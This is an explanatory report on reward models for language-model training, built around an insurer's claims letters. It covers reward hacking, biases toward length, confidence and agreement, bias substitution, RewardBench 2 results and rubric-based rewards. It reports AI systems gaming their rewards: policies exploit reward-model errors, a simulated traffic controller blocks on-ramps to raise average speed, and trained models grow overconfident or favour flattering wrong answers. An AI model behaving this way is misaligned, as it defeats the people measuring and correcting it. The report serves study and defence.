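Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the achievable gain. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of $2M$ draws. The KL budget $K$ sets a separate limit, because a policy that stays close to the starting one can't concentrate on the few best responses.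 The gain over the starting policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Even with $p = 1$, the most favourable case, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the data limit only from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations. A larger KL budget is useful only while the data can support it. Past that point, the policy is optimising the reward model's errors.

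To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the exact form remains open, but the returns clearly diminish. They still diminished when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

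The experiment used no human labels and simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses instead of training a policy. It also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The insurer can't tell from these results whether 1,000 more comparisons about familiar claims would help as much as 1,000 about new ones.

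### When a higher score counts as reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* uses the term reward hacking only when a policy ends up with a lower true reward than it started with, so a gain that is merely smaller than expected does not count. In one of the study's simulations, a controller for a few self-driving cars was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. The trained controller blocked the motorway on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway speed up while the cars behind the blockage stood still.

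To apply this definition, the insurer has to decide how much harm a wrong clause does compared with the good a right one does. In the earlier invented example, training produced 10 more letters per hundred with the right clause and 30 more with a wrong one. If a wrong clause does no harm, the letters have improved, but if it does more than a third as much harm as a right clause does good, they have become worse and the training counts as reward hacking.

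The study also derives a remedy. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the starting policy's responses. Let $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ be the optimised policy's gains in average proxy and true reward, and let $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

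where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is another measure of how far the policy has moved. Suppose $r = 0.6$ and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward has risen by at least a third of a standard deviation. If the same rise required a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true reward could have fallen by a whole one.

The remedy is to train on the right-hand side of the inequality, which amounts to a penalty on the square root of $\chi^2$. The right-hand side is zero for the starting policy, so its maximum is at least zero, and the policy that reaches that maximum can't be worse than the starting policy. This rules out reward hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty has to be. The insurer can estimate the correlation by having specialists score a sample of the starting model's letters.

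The two divergences differ most in how they treat responses that were rare before training. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability changed, while chi-squared averages the factor itself. If the trained model gives a response 1,000 times as often as before, that response counts for about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average. Chi-squared is therefore much stricter about the unfamiliar responses on which reward models tend to fail.

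In practice, the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties was small for language models. The researchers used a larger reward model as the true reward, and the starting policy scored 16.37 on it. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Results with KL varied more between runs. But the researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a company can't do without paying experts to judge the trained model's output.

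### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

A surface feature can enter preference data because it accompanies quality or because labellers mistake it for quality. The reward model is trained only on which response won, not on the reason. For example, long answers often contain more information, a confident answer sounds as if its writer knows the subject, and people may find an answer more convincing if it shares their opinion.

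Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five publicly available reward models for such biases. Four were close to the best available, and the fifth was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they gave each reward model a wrong and a right answer to school mathematics problems, with similar average lengths (184 and 171 words respectively). They then repeated the test with the right answers padded to an average of 477 words. The DeBERTa model did about as well as chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the right answer once it was padded, so it was responding to length.

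Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can go too far. A company that builds its reward model from one of these might therefore get one that is biased against thorough letters.

Formatting is harder to separate from content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures one aspect of it by counting the blank lines between paragraphs, since language models tend to write in several paragraphs. Fein and colleagues studied writing style more broadly by measuring how typical each response was of one language model's writing compared with other models', then correlating this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1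 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A reward model might therefore score one supplier's model higher than another's partly because of its style.

The effect of confidence was larger. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one stated without doubt. At the insurer, an honest letter may have to say that the company can't decide until an engineer has inspected the pipe, and a reward model with this bias would tend to score a firm but unfounded denial higher.

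To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no view, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A customer who writes that clause 4.2 obviously covers the damage makes the same kind of suggestion. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows how such a bias can enter through the data. Its researchers planted agreeable phrases in part of a preference dataset, and a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on that dataset was vulnerable to flattering but wrong answers.

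Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from finished reward models. For hedging, for example, they averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a point. It did not work for agreement, because lowering the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong also lowered it for agreeing with users who were right.

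### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of the strong reward models from the earlier study. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained four models at each setting. All the training runs also used a KL penalty.

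| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The length penalty shortened the responses, as intended, but the model's confidence also rose while its accuracy fell. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the researchers attribute the damage to the penalty.

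A company could easily have missed this problem, because it appeared only in the open-ended questions and the confidence measurements. Accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, stayed the same, and the model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, training still pushed the policy to raise its score, and once length was penalised, the policy's answers became more confident, which the reward model also scored highly. A length penalty also discourages hedges directly, because they add words. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, and it covers one small policy and one reward model. Either way, if an insurer trains a model to write shorter letters, the first words to go may be the ones that say what the company doesn't yet know.

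*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports a related problem when the reward comes from checking answers rather than a reward model. Developers of reasoning models often give longer correct answers slightly less reward, but simply adding this penalty often lowers performance. For direct preference optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

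Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true standard and test set, which differ only in the policy that training starts from. Any score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases. After training, one policy has improved without drifting towards a different bias, one has improved but drifted, one has become worse and drifted, and one has become worse without drifting. The test set can't be used to distinguish these outcomes because it doesn't contain the responses that the trained policies write.

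One published correction removes the overall relationship between length and reward across a whole dataset. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, and within single prompts all four newer models now tended to score longer responses lower. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, one model's best-of-n accuracy dropped by 3.6 points.

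The researchers reviewed 30 publications on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and then measuring the output's length, confidence and agreement with users as well as its correctness. The insurer would need to add its own measures, such as the share of letters that cite a wrong clause or make an unsupported promise.

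### KL penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

A KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have done, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. In the length-penalty experiment, the policy also picked up a new fault while a KL penalty was in force. The insurer still has to find out where to stop, which it can do by saving copies of the policy during training and having specialists mark a sample of letters from each. Small samples won't locate the peak exactly, but this matters little if the peak is broad.

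Another common remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and the system uses the average or lowest score. The idea is that a response that exploits one model's error will probably not get a high score from the others. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles help, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others. According to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

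Ensembles work only where the members make different mistakes. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested differed in how they scored length, so averaging them might cancel some of the length bias. But all five preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones, and averaging them would keep that preference. If the insurer trained five reward models on the same careless comparisons, all five would probably reward any citation of a clause.

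Fresh labels address the problem of unfamiliar responses most directly. The company trains the policy for a while, has people compare its new outputs, retrains the reward model on those comparisons and continues. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting one, the total gold score is

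$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold score is $\beta d$. Four rounds would add $1.39\,\beta d$, more than doubling it. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. It also assumes that every round has enough labels, which would be hard for a company that struggled to collect its first 2,000 labels.

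Fresh labels also leave $\alpha$ unchanged in this estimate, so they don't reduce the part of the score that is noise. They cannot correct a mistake that the labellers keep making, such as comparing letters without opening the contract.

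## Testing a reward model: what RewardBench 2 found and what a company must test itself

Before a company optimises against a reward model it has trained or downloaded, it needs to know whether the model's scores are good enough. Researchers usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that each come with a right response and one or more wrong ones. The reward model scores each response separately and passes a prompt if the right response gets the highest score. Its accuracy is the share of prompts it passes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

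### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots, taken from unreleased conversations that the users had agreed to share. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from public tests of language models. When accuracy on such a benchmark predicts results on those same tests, the shared prompts may be the reason.

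In five of the six categories, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25 per cent. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores.

| Category | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 82.7 | 84.6 |
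| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 41.9 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that properly declines a harmful request | 89.5 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | 86.2 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any wrong one | 83.7 | 81.2 |
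| Average | | | 76.5 | 84.1 |

The ties category uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

When RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, the leaders included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Skywork-Reward-V2 came later and has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models. *R-Align* (2026) reports a score of 87.9 for another model, but on pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

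Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed closely for models that the researchers trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models. The researchers see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

### Whether accuracy predicts better responses

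Malik and colleagues first checked whether their benchmark predicts results in best-of-n. An 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because 16 responses from a stronger model were too similar in quality to show differences between reward models. A company that uses a strong model may therefore gain less from a better reward model than this correlation suggests.

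The benchmark predicted much less about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The table shows six of the 17 runs. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so their figures are comparable only within a column.

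| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only, other settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
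| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best results in best-of-16 but almost no improvement in PPO, where one that scored 23 points lower improved the policy by six points. A very low score did predict failure. But without the three worst reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the other 14 is about −0.7. That figure partly reflects which reward models the researchers chose to include, and it does not show that a lower score is better.

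The difference came mainly from lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model was trained. Reward models worked well when they were built from the policy's own starting point or from a later version of Tulu, but not when they were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO.

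RewardBench 2 does not establish why lineage matters. It found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives, which might play a part. It tested only one policy, and only reward models that divide text into tokens in the same way, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

Other studies support the finding that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well training will go. *R-Align* took two judging models with similar benchmark results and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other's results collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on the first RewardBench did not always give a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making responses longer, while length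 stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers one explanation. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. The paper weighted errors by the harm they do, which usually improved the prediction, though it could still be weak. The gaps between scores also matter. If a reward model gives all of a policy's letters nearly the same score, the policy can learn little from them, even when the order is right.

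### Choosing from a leaderboard

An insurer that only wants to pick the best of several letters can reasonably start with the leading reward models. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of RewardBench 2, says that companies can use the benchmark to select a model for their domain when they filter data or choose among responses. The score in the relevant category is more useful than the average. Claims letters have to follow exact rules, and Claude Opus 4 chose the right response to precise instructions less than half the time, although its average of 76.5 looks strong.

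For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise companies to copy the leading reward model's recipe rather than use the finished model. The insurer would apply that model's preference data and training method to a copy of its own policy. It can do this if the policy is an open model. If the policy is a commercial model whose parameters the supplier keeps private, the insurer would have to rely on a reward model of another lineage and test it in training.

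### When the standard differs from general taste

RewardBench 2 covers qualities that most users want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can also predict one person's preferences. It took 2,830 questions from an existing dataset that lists, for each question, what the user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another designed to avoid them.

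Five people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's criteria, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. The rejected answers were still good by general standards, averaging 4.3 to 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones.

The reward models saw the question and the answers but not the user's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 72 to 76 per cent depending on the subject. The Skywork model that had scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 was right on only 67 to 72 per cent of pairs, where guessing would be right on 50 per cent. When the researchers gave Gemini the criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent. That comparison favours Gemini, because it had also written the answers from those criteria, but it suggests that the missing information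 caused most of the errors.

Even the 70 per cent may overstate how well general reward models handle personal preferences. The preferred answers were slightly better overall, and a simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" in each answer picked the preferred one 61 to 65 per cent of the time. But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so they were probably not relying on exact phrasing.

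The reward models became less accurate when they were given a user's past questions. When another model first turned that history into written criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. An insurer might likewise get better results by giving an LLM judge its written guidelines instead of a folder of old letters.

Ma and colleagues give thin evidence for calling accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and later results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those for two older personalised benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The least accurate of the six models came second in both uses. All six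 improved the responses in best-of-16, but PPO against two of them, with no KL penalty, left the policy worse on average than before training.

### Expert pairs and sample sizes

The insurer therefore needs its own test, starting with pairs of letters that were not used to train the reward model. It should hold out whole claims rather than single pairs, because a reward model trained on letters about one burst pipe may do better on another pair about the same pipe. Most of the letters should come from the language model that the insurer plans to train. Specialists then choose the better letter in each pair, with the contract open and no time limit.

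Suppose the reward model agrees with the specialists on 80 per cent of 400 pairs. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 4 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 76 to 84 per cent. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs, so plus or minus 2 points would require 1,600.

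If a second reward model scores 83 per cent, the insurer cannot yet conclude that it is better. When both models have judged the same pairs, only the pairs where exactly one was right help to compare them. If only the first was right on 30 pairs and only the second on 42, the difference is 12 pairs, with a standard error of $\sqrt{30+42}$, or about 8.5. Two equally good reward models would differ by at least that much about 16 per cent of the time. At this rate of disagreement, the insurer would need nearly 1,600 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 3-point difference.

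A second specialist should label the same pairs independently. If each takes five minutes per pair, 400 pairs will take the two of them about 67 hours in total. The rate at which they agree is a practical upper limit on the reward model's accuracy. If they agree on 85 per cent of pairs, a reward model that matches one of them on 83 per cent does about as well as a colleague would.

The ceiling is approximate because some disagreements are mistakes. If both specialists apply the same standard and make mistakes independently, a perfect reward model would match either one on about 92 per cent of pairs. The insurer can make the labels more reliable by asking a third specialist to settle disagreements. If agreement is as low as it was among Li and colleagues' raters, the insurer should revise its guidelines before testing any reward model.

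### Pairs that isolate one fault

Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests each reward model on easy pairs, where the right response has the more elaborate style, and on hard pairs, where the wrong response does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 88.9 per cent on the easy pairs but 42.1 per cent on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The same model scores a respectable 75.3 on RewardBench 2. The weakness is avoidable, since the newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 86.5 per cent on the hard pairs.

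To look for biases like those in the previous section, the insurer can take 100 sound letters and write a second version of each that changes one surface feature. For example, it might add three sentences that say nothing new, or break the text into bullet points. Neither version is better, so the reward model should prefer each about half the time. If it prefers the padded version more than 60 times, the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer should also check the size of the preference, since a reward model may always favour padding by a tiny amount. As in the ties category of RewardBench 2, the gap between two sound letters should be much smaller than the gap between a sound letter and a faulty one.

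The next pairs test whether the reward model prefers a polished letter to one that follows the rules. One letter is plain and correct, while the other is warm and fluent but cites clause 4.3 where clause 4.2 applies, or promises a payment that the contract excludes. A language model can write many of these pairs by following the rules in one version and breaking a chosen rule in the other, which is how Gemini wrote answers for Personalized RewardBench. People still have to check them. Ma and colleagues revised 156 of their 2,830 pairs after the first review and 26 after the second.

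The company should report the results separately for each rule, because a reward model may catch every unsupported promise but miss most wrong clauses. Even if the reward model makes no mistakes on 100 pairs, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 pairs without a mistake.

### Blind review of the letters it selects

Pairs prepared in advance cannot include every kind of letter that the reward model might overrate. Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to find more of these kinds. The policy writes 16 letters for each of 200 new claims, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Specialists compare that letter with one drawn at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which. The random letter is a necessary control because it shows how well the policy does without the reward model.

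If the reward model's choice made no difference, specialists would prefer its letters in about 100 of the 200 comparisons. They would have to prefer them in at least 114 for the insurer to be reasonably confident that the reward model helps. The specialists should also note any serious fault in either letter, since the reward model's letters could win most comparisons even if more of them promised too much. Repeating the review with 64 letters per claim would show whether quality starts to fall as selection becomes stronger.

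The last test is a short training run, because a reward model that works well in best-of-n sampling may still fail in reinforcement learning. Specialists compare letters from copies of the policy saved during the run with letters from the starting model, again without knowing which is which. Malik and colleagues reported the best copy from a range of training settings, so a company that tries only one setting may get a worse result.

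Detecting a rare fault takes more letters than measuring general preference. Suppose 6 per cent of letters cited a wrong clause before training and 12 per cent do afterwards. With 200 letters from each model, the 6-point increase has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so reviewers could only just detect the doubling.

### A final measure kept out of training

After these tests, the insurer will have used the results to choose a reward model, a length of training and perhaps a strength for the KL penalty. Each choice favours whatever scored well, even by luck, as best-of-n does when choosing among letters. Suppose 20 versions of a reward model all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the insurer tests each on a different set of 400 pairs. The highest measured accuracy will be about 84 per cent. Using the same pairs for all 20 would usually reduce this effect but not remove it.

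Anything that contributed to the reward is even less suitable as a final check. In the *R-Align* experiment, the reward rose for both the policy that was improving and the one that was getting worse, and only separate tests revealed the difference. An LLM judge using the same rubric as the reward would probably share its errors.

The insurer should therefore set aside a group of claims at the start and not use them until it has made every other choice. Specialists who did not label the training pairs can then check letters from the old and new models against the contracts, counting wrong clauses, wrong amounts and unsupported promises. If the team changes the reward in response to a disappointing result, it will need new claims for the next final check, because the first group has become part of development.

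## Expert rubrics as the reward: Scale AI's legal model and later studies

If a company's specialists have no time to label thousands of pairs of responses, the company can ask them to write a rubric describing what a good response contains. An LLM judge then applies the rubric to every response during training. People can read a rubric, unlike a reward model's parameters, and vendors present this as a main advantage of the method.

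### From a list of criteria to a reward

The experts, or a language model working from an expert's answer, word each criterion so that a judge can mark it as met or not met. A formula then combines the marks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

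Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The division makes rewards comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics.

The researchers sort criteria into four classes. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The fourth class, pitfalls, covers common mistakes and has a weight of 0.9. The researchers word a pitfall as something to avoid, so a response earns the 0.9 by not making the mistake.

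Alternatively, the judge can read the response alongside the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. The judge decides how much each criterion matters, so nobody has to choose numerical weights, but there are no separate marks from which to recompute the score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from the single score, and describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but harder to tune.

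Most studies of rubric rewards use a form of reinforcement fine-tuning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments). It calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so only reward differences within the group affect the model.

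### A wrong summary that scores higher

Suppose the insurer wants short summaries of its contracts with repair firms. One contract requires a plumbing firm to reach a burst pipe within 24 hours of the insurer's call. The insurer may withhold 10 per cent of the fee for a late visit, either side may withdraw with 60 days' notice, and Ohio law governs the contract. Summary A gives the first three terms correctly and leaves out the governing law. Summary B covers all four but says the firm has 72 hours to arrive.

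| Criterion | Class | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the firm's deadline for reaching a burst pipe | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| States what the insurer may do if the firm is late | Important | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| States how either side can end the contract | Important | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Names the governing law | Optional | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids advice on whether to renew | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met | Met |
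| Reward | | 3.6 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The first criterion requires only that the summary state a deadline, and B states one, so even a judge that makes no mistakes gives B full marks. An employee who relied on B would complain two days too late. If these were the only two summaries in the group, GRPO would give A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. The small gap between their rewards would not make the update smaller, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any gap between two responses to the same size.

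The insurer can fix this by writing the answer into the criterion: "States that the firm must reach a burst pipe within 24 hours of the insurer's call." B's reward then falls to 0.72. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics are often this specific. One rubric for a medical question requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. But a criterion like this fits only one contract, so someone has to read each contract before the insurer can train on it. A generic list of criteria would save that work, but in Gunjal and colleagues' tests it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

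### Scale AI's legal model

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data and model training to other businesses. Scale describes using the method to train a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to write analyses of legal cases. This account is written for business customers and ends with an invitation to book a sales meeting.

Each rubric had 7 to 20 items in the same four classes. In one case, a company that counted stock for shops argued that West Virginia should exempt it from sales tax because it provided "electronic data processing services". The judge used the rubric to check whether the analysis recognised that the court had ruled against the company, applied the statute's definition of the exemption, and explained that customers were really paying for the counting. The judge was also given the correct outcome. It returned a mark for each criterion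 and a single overall score, which was the reward for GRPO training.

Scale trained on 51 cases and tested on 41, measuring how often each model named the winning side.

| Model | Training for this task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 71.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 76.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rubric reward | 79.49 |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 41, but they match 28, 30 and 31 correct out of 39. If 39 is the true total, the trained model beat GPT-4.1 by one case and its own starting point by three. The 95 per cent interval around the trained model's score runs from about 67 to 92 per cent, which includes both other results.

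The test also doesn't show how much the rubric added. A program can check who won a case, so for comparison, Scale could have trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for naming the right side and 0 for the wrong one. The scores also don't measure whether the analyses cited the right statutes or reasoned well, which a law firm would presumably want from the rubric.

### The study behind the product

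*Rubrics as Rewards* is a much larger study. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For the medical tests they used HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
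|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric scored 12 points above the plain rating. A reference answer alone, without a rubric, gained nearly 8 of those points, so most of the benefit may come from giving the judge expert knowledge in some form. This is encouraging for companies, because a model can draft the rubrics if experts supply good answers.

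HealthBench is a favourable test for the method because it also scores responses against rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both training and testing, so exploiting the judge's errors could raise the test score as well as the reward. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't depend on a judge's subjective scoring, the relative gain over the plain rating was up to 7 per cent, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

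In its account for customers, Scale says that the method beat "preference-based baselines". The baselines it names are the two kinds of judge's rating in the table, and neither uses human comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues did not train a reward model on preference pairs, so the insurer can't learn from their study whether a rubric works better than such a model. Li and colleagues compared the two in their experiment with computer-repair plans and found that neither was clearly better.

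### Criteria taken from a model's own mistakes

A company can collect the errors its model makes instead of asking experts which errors to expect. For *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), Weir, Sanders and colleagues took 200 wrong solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the correct answers. For each error, Claude wrote a short description, a keyword for the kinds of problem it applies to, and instructions for recognising it. During training, a cheaper judge, Amazon Nova Lite, looked up the entries relevant to each new solution. The reward was 1 if no listed error applied and 0 otherwise.

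On competition mathematics, the model solved 5.5 per cent of test problems before this training. Training with Nova Lite's unaided verdict raised this to 10.5 per cent, and adding the error list raised it to 15.2 per cent. Training with a check of each answer against the known solution, which the rubric was meant to replace, raised it to 16.1 per cent. On software repairs, the share of usable patches rose to 20 per cent with the error list, compared with 2.5 per cent for the unaided judge. But a patch counted as usable if it was not empty and ran without an error, and only 2 of the 80 repairs (2.5 per cent) were correct.

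Weir and colleagues, several of them at AWS, measured accuracy every ten steps and reported the best result, which somewhat inflates every method's score. They also say the approach needs few correct answers, but they don't count the 1,600 worked solutions on which they first trained the model.

The error list worked best with a penalty for very short solutions, probably because they contain fewer steps in which the judge can find a listed error. A rubric of required content instead rewards longer responses, since they have more chances to mention each item.

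### Research plans and lenient judges

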